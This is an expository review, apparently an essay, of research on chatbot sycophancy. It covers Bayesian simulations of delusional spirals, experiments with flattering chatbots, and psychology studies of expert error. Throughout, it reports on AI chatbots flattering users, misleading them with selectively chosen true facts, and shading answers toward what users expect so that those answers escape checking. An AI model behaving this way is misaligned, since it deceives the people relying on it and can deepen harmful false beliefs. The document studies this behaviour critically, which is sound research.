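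The truthful chatbot looks safer here than it would be in practice because Chandra and colleagues, for convenience, gave it only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find at least one misleading fact in 99.4% of rounds, and would have nearly as much freedom as a chatbot that invents facts. A real chatbot answering a question about hospital software can choose from thousands of true statements.

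Professionals who check a chatbot's claims one by one can catch invented claims but not omissions. A consultant could confirm that hospitals are short of nurses, that managers spend hours on rotas and that a rival firm has just raised money, and still not learn that hospitals are tied into long contracts with their present suppliers. To notice the omission, she needs to know what a balanced answer would have contained, and a specialist in hospital purchasing is more likely to know that than a specialist in software.

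### Knowing that the chatbot flatters

Awareness helped the simulated user a great deal. The marketing trade site PPC Land points out that the charts' vertical axis stops at 1.5% for aware users but goes up to 60% for unaware users.

The aware user checks whether the chatbot's replies depend on what she says. Suppose she is undecided and voices each opinion half the time. An impartial chatbot will agree with her in about half the rounds, while one that is always sycophantic and can make things up will agree in every round. An impartial chatbot would agree ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so she soon recognises constant flattery and discounts the replies.

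Moderate flattery is harder to recognise. At π = 0.5 the inventing chatbot agrees in 75% of rounds, which could mean that it is flattering the user or that the evidence really supports her. If the first replies happen to support the falsehood, she may conclude that the chatbot is fairly honest and the falsehood probably true. Spirals among aware users become less common once π reaches 0.6, because the flattery is then easier to recognise. Flattery is also harder to recognise in a chatbot limited to true facts, since even at π = 1 it agrees in only 74% of rounds, about as often as an inventing chatbot that flatters half the time. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is why the truthful chatbot misleads aware users more often than the inventing one.

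Chandra and colleagues compare the result with Bayesian persuasion, a finding from economics in which a prosecutor who controls what evidence gets gathered can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. But the aware user's error rate has a strict limit. When a claim is false, evidence that favours it by 99 to 1 will turn up in at most one conversation in 99, provided that the user's assumptions about her source are correct. The aware user's assumptions are correct on average, because she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and the simulation covers them evenly. Averaged over all values of π, then, her rate of spirals cannot be much above 1%. A well-calibrated person who is 99% sure will be wrong about once in a hundred times anyway, so the aware user's failure rate is close to what anyone that certain should expect. Chandra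 and colleagues are still right that a small increase would matter among a billion users.

The aware user can discount the flattery and still not know whether the tool will sell. When π is high, her estimate stays near 50% because she has no reliable source of information. She avoids the delusion but learns little, so a professional in that position would have to ask someone else.

Real people don't always discount flattery when they notice it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users became more sceptical, while others accepted the flattery as valid or even welcomed it. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

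### Does the simulation clear users of irrationality?

The case of the unaware user only partly supports Chandra and colleagues' argument that spirals are not a sign of irrationality, because she reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. She is so certain of this that no evidence can change her mind. A careful person would eventually find the constant agreement odd. The evidence in this simulated world is mixed, so even if the user were right about vaccines, an impartial chatbot would contradict her in two rounds out of five. It would agree with her twenty times in a row only about once in 27,000 tries. A real expert also knows that a sound proposal normally attracts objections, and could treat their absence as a warning.

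Whether the false assumption was reasonable depends on who made it and when. Torres thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine, which was an understandable mistake in spring 2025, when even OpenAI ran no pre-release test for sycophancy. The same mistake would be harder to excuse now in someone who works with these systems.

Chandra and colleagues also describe their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how robust people can be. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* infers that real people should fare worse. That doesn't follow for users who are unaware of sycophancy. Someone who gives chatbot replies little weight, so that each confirming reply multiplies the odds by only 1.1, would need 49 net confirmations to go from even odds to 99%, rather than the ideal reasoner's 12. This person is a worse Bayesian by the simulation's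 standards but much harder to mislead. An engineer who dismisses any chatbot output about business could resist being misled for longer than the ideal reasoner without knowing anything about sycophancy.

The simulated user also has no outside check, because everything she learns after the first round comes from the chatbot. Suppose the consultant started undecided, has had 12 net confirmations and now calls hospital managers. If a refusal is four times as likely when there is no market as when there is one, and the managers decide independently, four refusals divide her odds by 256. Her confidence that there is a market falls from 99% to about 34%. The four refusals outweigh the dozen flattering replies because each refusal is stronger evidence and nobody selected it to please her.

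Later theoretical work bears on this point. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow equations from physics to describe a belief that flattery can lock in place. Let x be the logarithm of the odds that a user gives to a delusion. In the simplest version,

dx/dt = ax − 2r sinh x.

The first term is the push from flattery, and the second is the user's natural drift back to uncertainty. The strength of the push, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. When x is small, sinh x is nearly x, so a slight leaning fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. Above 2r, the user settles into one of two firm beliefs, depending on the initial leaning. Strong, authentic outside evidence can still push the belief back to reality.

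In Ghosh and colleagues' model, a is zero for a user with no love of flattery, so nothing can start the spiral. Chandra and colleagues found that awareness left some risk. The two results appear to conflict because Ghosh and colleagues assume that flattery barely affects an informed user. They did not estimate a or r from real people, so the equation cannot show how many users are near the threshold.

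They also suggest a practical test. A user can start several separate conversations from a neutral position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot finds evidence for whichever side the user leans towards, it is probably sycophantic. The consultant could do this in ten minutes with the chatbot's memory turned off.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds friends and colleagues to the model, whom they say earlier models had left out. In simulated networks, a few well-connected people who learn the truth and ignore the crowd can bring everyone else out of a shared delusion. This result depends on the researchers' assumption that those few people learn the truth. Brooks's friend Louis had no independent way to learn it and was drawn in.

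### Checking only the surprising answers

Professionals who check a chatbot's answers may check the wrong ones if they accept answers that fit what they already know and investigate only those that don't. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this habit, which seems efficient, can make sycophancy advantageous even if nobody rewards agreement.

They imagine a company whose model is less reliable in the user's field than in the company's advertisements. The model's honest estimate lies between what the user expects, μ₀, and what its evidence indicates, s:

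honest estimate = μ₀ + β(s − μ₀).

The weight β is between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more reliable model. Suppose the user expects 100 hospitals to buy the tool, the evidence points to 20, and β is 0.5. The honest estimate is 60. An answer of 80 would be sycophantic, because it is closer to her expectation than the honest estimate is, and an answer of 40 would be exaggerated.

If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating. A reliable model gives its evidence more weight, so its honest answers tend to be further from what the user expects, and an unreliable model can look reliable if its answers are more surprising than its evidence justifies. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company gains by moving some answers closer to her expectation, where she is less likely to check, because a check tends to expose an unreliable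 model. Cheng and Reshidi prove that complete honesty is not the company's best policy under any pattern of checking.

Nobody has shown that a company sets its model's behaviour this way, and training on users' approval can produce sycophancy without any such strategy. The result still identifies a weakness in checking unwelcome answers more thoroughly than welcome ones, a habit that many professionals have good reasons for. Cheng and Reshidi note that the habit makes sense for someone who is blamed for an error only when the answer led them to depart from the status quo. The consultant would do better to investigate the forecast that pleased her as thoroughly as the one that didn't, although in this theory, if she always did so, she would get overstated answers instead of flattering ones.

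### What clinical theories add

Psychiatrists have proposed theories that account for the user's moods, attachments and social life. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the user expresses a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the strengthened belief enters the conversation that shapes the next reply. Human biases reinforce the loop at each turn. These include confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever fits an existing belief, and motivated reasoning, which leads people towards conclusions they find comforting.

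This loop can strengthen both the delusion and the user's impression that the chatbot is a friend who understands. The Bayesian simulation includes only the delusion. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how far chatbots encourage emotional attachment, treats the two kinds of reinforcement as separate. A chatbot can endorse a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or encourage a bond the user never asked for without agreeing to anything false.

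Attachment, mood and isolation would each change a different part of the simulation. A user who trusts the chatbot as a friend may give its replies more weight. If she counted each reply twice, she would need only six net confirmations, instead of 12, to go from even odds to 99% confidence. Mood can change what she says. When the chatbot can make things up and π = 0.6, an undecided user gets support for the false idea in 46% of rounds. If she is elated and states the grand version every time, this rises to 76%. Isolation removes the people who might have disagreed. Dohnány and colleagues point out that socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so lose chances to test their ideas on others.

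These factors could affect an expert as much as anyone else. They also reinforce one another, since lonely people tend to use chatbots more, and heavy use leaves less time for company. The simulation fixes every conversation at 100 rounds, so loneliness and enthusiasm cannot prolong it. The simulated chatbot also has no memory of its own replies. In the real logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbot's earlier endorsements were the strongest influence keeping a delusion going, so the simulation may underestimate the danger of long conversations.

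Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop with 300 short simulated conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. In each, the employee began by asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message (coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot). But the same model played both parts and judged the result, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. The experiment shows that the model adapts to a paranoid partner, but it is weak evidence of how a person would react.

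Psychiatrists in London and Germany proposed a second clinical theory, the "amplification spiral", in the journal *Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience*. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes its three ingredients: the chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to the user, and avoids contradiction. People who talk alike tend to trust each other, so the copying may create an attachment that makes the agreement more persuasive. With a professional, the chatbot would also copy the jargon of their field, and could therefore seem like a well-informed colleague. The psychiatrists stress that the spiral is a hypothesis and that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused the illness (Kashmir Life, *Beware, AI Chatbots Create 'Amplification Spiral' that Could Trigger 'AI Psychosis'*).

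*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with *folie à deux* is more figurative than accurate, because a chatbot has no psychotic illness to pass on and the user may not simply be a healthy person with an absurd belief. The objection affects whether one might expect separation to work as a treatment. Separation often cures the healthy partner in a *folie à deux*, but Taka's delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT.

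Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative, and the role of attachment is one of its less certain parts. They cite a study in which people changed their answers to general-knowledge questions after advice from a chatbot. The chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted these changes better than its perceived consciousness did. A professional who would never befriend a chatbot might therefore still defer to one that seemed intelligent.

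## Experiments on flattering advice, heavy use and emotional state

A simulated user follows the rules its modellers set. To learn how flattery affects real people, researchers have to randomly assign some people to a flattering chatbot and others to something else, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the replies.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, did this with a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. Their 557 online participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they guessed and rated again. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 tempts people into something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Chance decided how the chatbot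 behaved:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | – |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
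| Ran the game with its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot affected people in much the same way as the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Random even numbers helped five times as many people find the rule. Seven in ten of that group still missed it, but the more general benefit was that they became much less confident. A consultant who lost confidence in this way would not know what was wrong with a project but would have a reason to ask someone.

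The effect on confidence was large, with changes differing by about one standard deviation between people shown sequences that fitted their guess and people shown sequences that broke it. The difference in discovery between those two groups could be due to chance. Dropout is another weakness, because 16% of the random-list group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

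Batista and Griffiths also prove that confidence can grow without bringing people any closer to the truth. Let d₀ be the first evidence a person sees. The person states a guess, choosing each rule h as often as they believe it, and the chatbot then produces an example d₁ that fits the guess. If the person takes d₁ for impartial evidence and applies Bayes' rule, then on average

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

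Suppose everyone starts out 80% sure that the rule is "goes up by two" and 20% sure that it is "all even". After many rounds, nearly everyone is certain of one rule, but about 80% are certain of the wrong one, so the chatbot has made people more confident without adding to their knowledge.

### Quarrels and political opinions

People usually have more at stake in a personal conflict than in a number puzzle. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in three experiments, published in *Science* in March as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first checked how chatbots treat people who are at fault, using 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

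In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

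| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

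Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but it swayed their judgment just as much, so distrusting AI was not enough to protect them. The wording made no significant difference to participants' judgment either, so a cold, technical tone would not have made the flattery safer. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, and participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest.

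Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first experiment, which was about gun control. Some participants talked to an ordinary GPT-4o, some to one instructed to validate them and some to one instructed to challenge them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

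Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. Validation also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. Yet people regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

In the last experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of compliments and facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, while compliments accounted for most of their enjoyment. Professionals who believe they can ignore the compliments and use the information may therefore still be swayed by it. The result also supports the simulation's finding that carefully selected true statements can mislead.

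### A flattering chatbot that drew people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a very different result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose alone, for some they talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, and for the rest they talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

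The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% favoured the participant's leaning, and it tended to flatter in all 30 tasks. If people simply absorbed this, those who leaned towards a high figure would end up higher and those who leaned towards a low one would end up lower. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between the two groups' final choices, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices vary. Without a chatbot the gap was 1.03. After the chat, people who leaned high chose 0.113 lower than they would have done alone, and people who leaned low chose 0.103 higher:

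change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

The flattering chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart, though the survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy.

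Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, subtract it and use the rest. Suppose Ann thinks a company will earn 40, Ben thinks 80, and the chatbot's evidence points to 60. The chatbot shades its answer by 10 towards each of them, so Ann hears 50 and Ben hears 70. If both know about the shading, both can work back to 60. If the chatbot shades by 20 while they still allow for only 10, Ann ends up at 50 and Ben at 70, closer than before but still 20 apart. They would end up at the same numbers if the chatbot shaded by 10 and they allowed for no shading.

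The results for the extra-sycophantic chatbot fit this account. It raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%, and the gap shrank by only 0.033, which is indistinguishable from no change. But that chatbot also gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers, so people may have had less to learn from it. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who use AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, as one would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount flattery. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to them. The experiment did not measure how much flattery participants expected.

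Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but most did so less strongly than the experiment's chatbot, so an unusually frank chatbot does not explain the result.

### What users reward

Users' taste for flattery matters because developers train models partly on approval. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

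Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to reconcile these findings. They compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

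Two hundred people then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. People seem to dislike contradiction without wanting more flattery, and the default already flattered them a good deal. The ratings do not show that people preferred wrong answers, because a separate test measured accuracy and the objective version may also have sounded colder.

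The objective version did make people lose confidence more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise two emails, one a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ measurably between versions. A short complaint gives a frank critic little to find compared with a business plan, which may have a fatal flaw.

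When people can compare chatbots directly, many choose the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. They chose the affirming one 54.6% of the time, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

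### Why the results differ

These experiments compare flattery with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval. The increase of 1.04 points in their live chat, which they put at 25%, implies average ratings of about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. If people who had consulted nobody would also have given themselves 5.2, then the whole difference came from criticism lowering the ratings, and flattery had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection, and add that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from standard chatbots, and some effect only from chatbots explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge.

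A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, gives the objection some support. A single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. But a neutral chatbot may not be a clean comparison either, because when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

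Cheng and colleagues' results are relevant to a consultant who could ask either a candid colleague or a chatbot, because they show what people lose when they hear approval instead of criticism. A consultant who would decide alone without a chatbot is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who on average gained something from a chatbot that flattered them.

The chatbots also differed in how much they could contribute. In the economic tasks, a chatbot could do the arithmetic or raise a consideration that the participant had missed. In the number puzzle, it could only choose the next example, and in a quarrel, it had only one side's account. A founder's business idea combines these situations, because the chatbot has information about pricing and regulation but gets most of its information about the founder's customers from the founder.

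In Cheng and colleagues' data, flattery changed people's views about twice as much when a dispute was imagined as when it was real. People already know a lot about a quarrel they lived through, which may limit how much a reply can change their view of it. However, other differences between the conditions could also explain part of the gap. The imagined disputes involved one written reply and a clear fault, while the real ones involved a live chat about more ambiguous events.

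None of these tasks resembles a project that someone cares deeply about. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, with only a few dollars at stake, and could change their minds without embarrassment. Biesma had given up his freelance work and hired developers, so doubting Eva also meant doubting those decisions.

Average effects can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that flattery makes 99 people in 100 slightly more accurate and leads one to ruin. An experiment that measures the average effect would correctly show an improvement, because one person barely changes the average. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore weak evidence about spirals, although it is good evidence about ordinary advice.

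### Three and four weeks of use

A conversation of a few minutes cannot show the effects of repeated use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

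By the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one had any effect.

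Surprisingly, among people who talked for longer, those assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, became more dependent than those who could discuss anything. Professionals who use a chatbot strictly for work may therefore be wrong to think that attachment is a risk only for people who confide in it. This finding is tentative because it depends on comparing heavy and light users, and the experiment did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot.

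The trial also had no heavy users by the standards of the known cases. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. That is about 13 hours in total, less than Brooks spent on an average day of his spiral. Fang and colleagues' four main outcomes were loneliness, social contact, dependence and compulsive use, and did not include whether people came to believe anything false.

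Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, published in May 2026, comes closer to addressing the question. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without one. Every other day, those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters such as relationships, habits and career decisions, and they rated how certain they were after each conversation.

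Certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot were more certain than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. They also did not start rating themselves further above the average person, unlike participants in Rathje and colleagues' short experiments. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that repeated flattery steadily inflates confidence in most users.

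However, the trial left out much of what might produce a spiral. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not build on its earlier praise. In the real logs, this buildup of praise did the most to keep a delusion going. Participants also chose from 16 topics and did not have to pursue one idea for three weeks, so someone who asked about a sister one day and exercise another had no single belief that could grow.

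People's sense that the chatbot understood them did grow, and it grew faster with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the affirming chatbot also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before but became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

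Flattery could make people less likely to seek an outside opinion even when it leaves their confidence unchanged. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with an affirming or neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who received affirmation expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations) and concerned personal advice. If they carry over to work, a consultant might not call a sceptical colleague, despite being no surer of the project, because they feel they have already discussed it enough.

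### Emotional state

A user's emotions could make them easier to persuade, or could change what the chatbot writes. Experiments have mainly studied the second effect.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tests the effects of making a model kinder. The researchers had chatbot replies rewritten to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, with instructions to preserve every fact and leave code and equations unchanged. Models trained on these replies made more errors than the original models. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user's message expressed sadness.

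This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that warm wording made no difference, because they changed only the tone and kept the verdict the same, whereas training for warmth also changed the verdict. A warm chatbot may therefore be dangerous less because of its tone than because it is wrong more often, especially with unhappy users. An engineer who mentions a recent bereavement while asking about a design could get a worse answer than a colleague who asks the same question without mentioning one.

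These tests used written messages rather than distressed people, so they cannot show whether sadness makes someone more willing to accept a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and attachment but not false beliefs. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people's preference for the affirming chatbot grew. Feeling understood and being in a better mood statistically accounted for part of that growth, but greater certainty did not. This suggests that emotion brings people back to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that emotion makes them believe what the chatbot says.

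### The combination nobody has tested here

The claim that confidence, emotional strain and weeks of conversation act together is stronger than the claim that each matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery raises a rested person's certainty by 3 points after one conversation and by 6 after three weeks of conversations, and raises an exhausted person's by 6 after one conversation. If the effects of exhaustion and time simply add up, an exhausted person will gain 9 points after three weeks. If the gain is 25, exhaustion and time each increase the other's effect, and a trial of rested people over three weeks or of exhausted people over ten minutes would miss most of the danger.

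These experiments have tested how flattery affects confidence over minutes and, with chat histories cleared, over three weeks. They have also tested how a sad message changes the replies of a chatbot trained to be warm. None varied the user's emotional state and the length of use together, or compared people who started out confident in their field with people who did not. The idea that these three factors interact therefore remains a hypothesis, based on case reports and on theories that assume it.

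Researchers could test part of this fairly easily. They could ask people to develop one modest idea of their own for a month, assign them either a flattering or a neutral chatbot with its memory switched on, and record their sleep, mood and certainty every day. Strain such as bereavement or 36 hours without sleep would be much harder to assign, since no ethics committee would let researchers impose it. A trial might also be too small to include a severe case. If one heavy user in 10,000 fell into a severe spiral, a trial with 1,364 participants would have only about a 13% chance of including one.

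## Studies of expert error from before chatbots

For half a century, psychologists have studied how able people make mistakes. Their research did not involve flattering software, so it can only suggest what to expect from such software. But it tests the user-deficit account more directly than surveys of chatbot victims do, because it measures how well people reason.

### Analytic thinkers and empty profundities

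The best evidence for the user-deficit account comes from studies of how people rate meaningless sentences. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues had about 280 Canadian students rate the profundity of ten sentences that websites had assembled at random from buzzwords. A typical sentence of this kind is "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which is grammatical but meaningless. On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students gave an average above 3.

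The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who avoided such mistakes tended to rate the empty sentences as less profound. The correlation was −0.33, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with vocabulary was −0.37. In a second study, of 187 American adults, the correlation with scores on an abstract reasoning test was −0.27.

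Someone who rates everything low would also score well on this measure, so Pennycook and colleagues added real motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". Among 114 people, better reasoners rated the empty sentences lower than others did but showed no clear difference on the real quotations. In a larger group of 232, they rated both lower, and the correlation between reasoning and telling the two apart fell from 0.23 to 0.10, which could be chance. The evidence that analytic people accept less nonsense is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are good at distinguishing it from meaningful statements.

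Reflective people are also somewhat less likely to believe conspiracy theories. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 145 samples, the correlation between reflective thinking and these beliefs was −0.19. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 44% of the more reflective half hold these beliefs more strongly than the typical person, compared with 56% of the less reflective half.

It is less certain that reflection itself reduces these beliefs. Bayrak, Sümer and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief*, conclude that it does, and criticise earlier experiments for using weak methods to make people reflect. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, note that large replications of two earlier experiments failed to find the effect.

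Imhoff and Bertlich also raise a problem that matters more for professionals, which is that most of this research used absurd conspiracy theories. Researchers in their laboratory in Germany invented six theories, three that people had rated as fairly plausible and three as implausible. Participants who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test agreed more with the implausible theories, but test scores were unrelated to agreement with the plausible ones. In a second study, the researchers supplied evidence that made the same theory look more or less likely. Thinking style was again related to belief only when the evidence had made the theory implausible.

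A reflective accountant may therefore be better able to reject the claim that he lives in a false universe. Reflection would help him much less with the claim that hospitals will buy a scheduling tool, because nothing about that claim would make him stop to question it.

### Intelligence and one's own side

A founder also has to weigh the evidence against their own plan. Psychologists define myside bias as the tendency to judge, collect and produce evidence in favour of what one already believes. In one experiment, some participants read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% of them wanted the United States to ban it. Others read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among participants of above-median intelligence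 as among the rest.

Other tests gave similar results. When people wrote arguments for and against a proposal, more intelligent people wrote more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less strongly related to how many they wrote against their own position. On 15 policy questions, people's circumstances biased their views. Smokers, for example, played down the harm of second-hand smoke. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of these questions. However, most participants were university students, and a study with a wider range of ability might have found a stronger relationship.

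Intelligence does help when the instructions tell people to set their opinions aside. More intelligent people do better when asked to assume that everything people smoke is healthy and then judge only whether a conclusion follows. They can put a belief aside but don't notice on their own that they should. Many professional procedures provide the reminder, such as a referee's form with a section for a paper's weaknesses. A chatbot conversation about one's own invention has no such form, so an engineer who reviews other people's designs ruthlessly may never review their own.

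The bias blind spot is the belief that other people are more biased than oneself. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on cognitive tests had larger blind spots, and that people's estimates of their own bias were generally unrelated to their actual bias. The New Yorker covered this under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that West and colleagues had said twice that most biases weaken as ability rises. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, likewise note that people who reason well on novel problems tend to do better on tests of rationality.

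Intelligence thus gives people uneven protection, but it is not a liability. It helps them solve many puzzles and recognize absurd claims, but does little to make them fair judges of their own ideas. An intelligent user may also be quick to see how flattery could mislead somebody else.

### Feeling expert and being expert

Domain expertise differs from both intelligence and domain confidence. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning studied confidence by asking people about things that do not exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge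 they claimed of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, describes a likely reason for this overclaiming. Someone confident in their knowledge of biology sees the invented word "meta-toxin", finds it faintly familiar because it resembles real words like "metabolic", and mistakes the familiarity for a memory. When the researchers warned people that some terms were fake, everyone became more cautious, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the rest, so showing off does not explain the result.

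The researchers also raised some participants' confidence directly by giving them an easy quiz about famous American cities. Others took a hard quiz about obscure places or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt knowledgeable about geography and were more likely to claim familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, the feeling of expertise must have caused some of the false claims.

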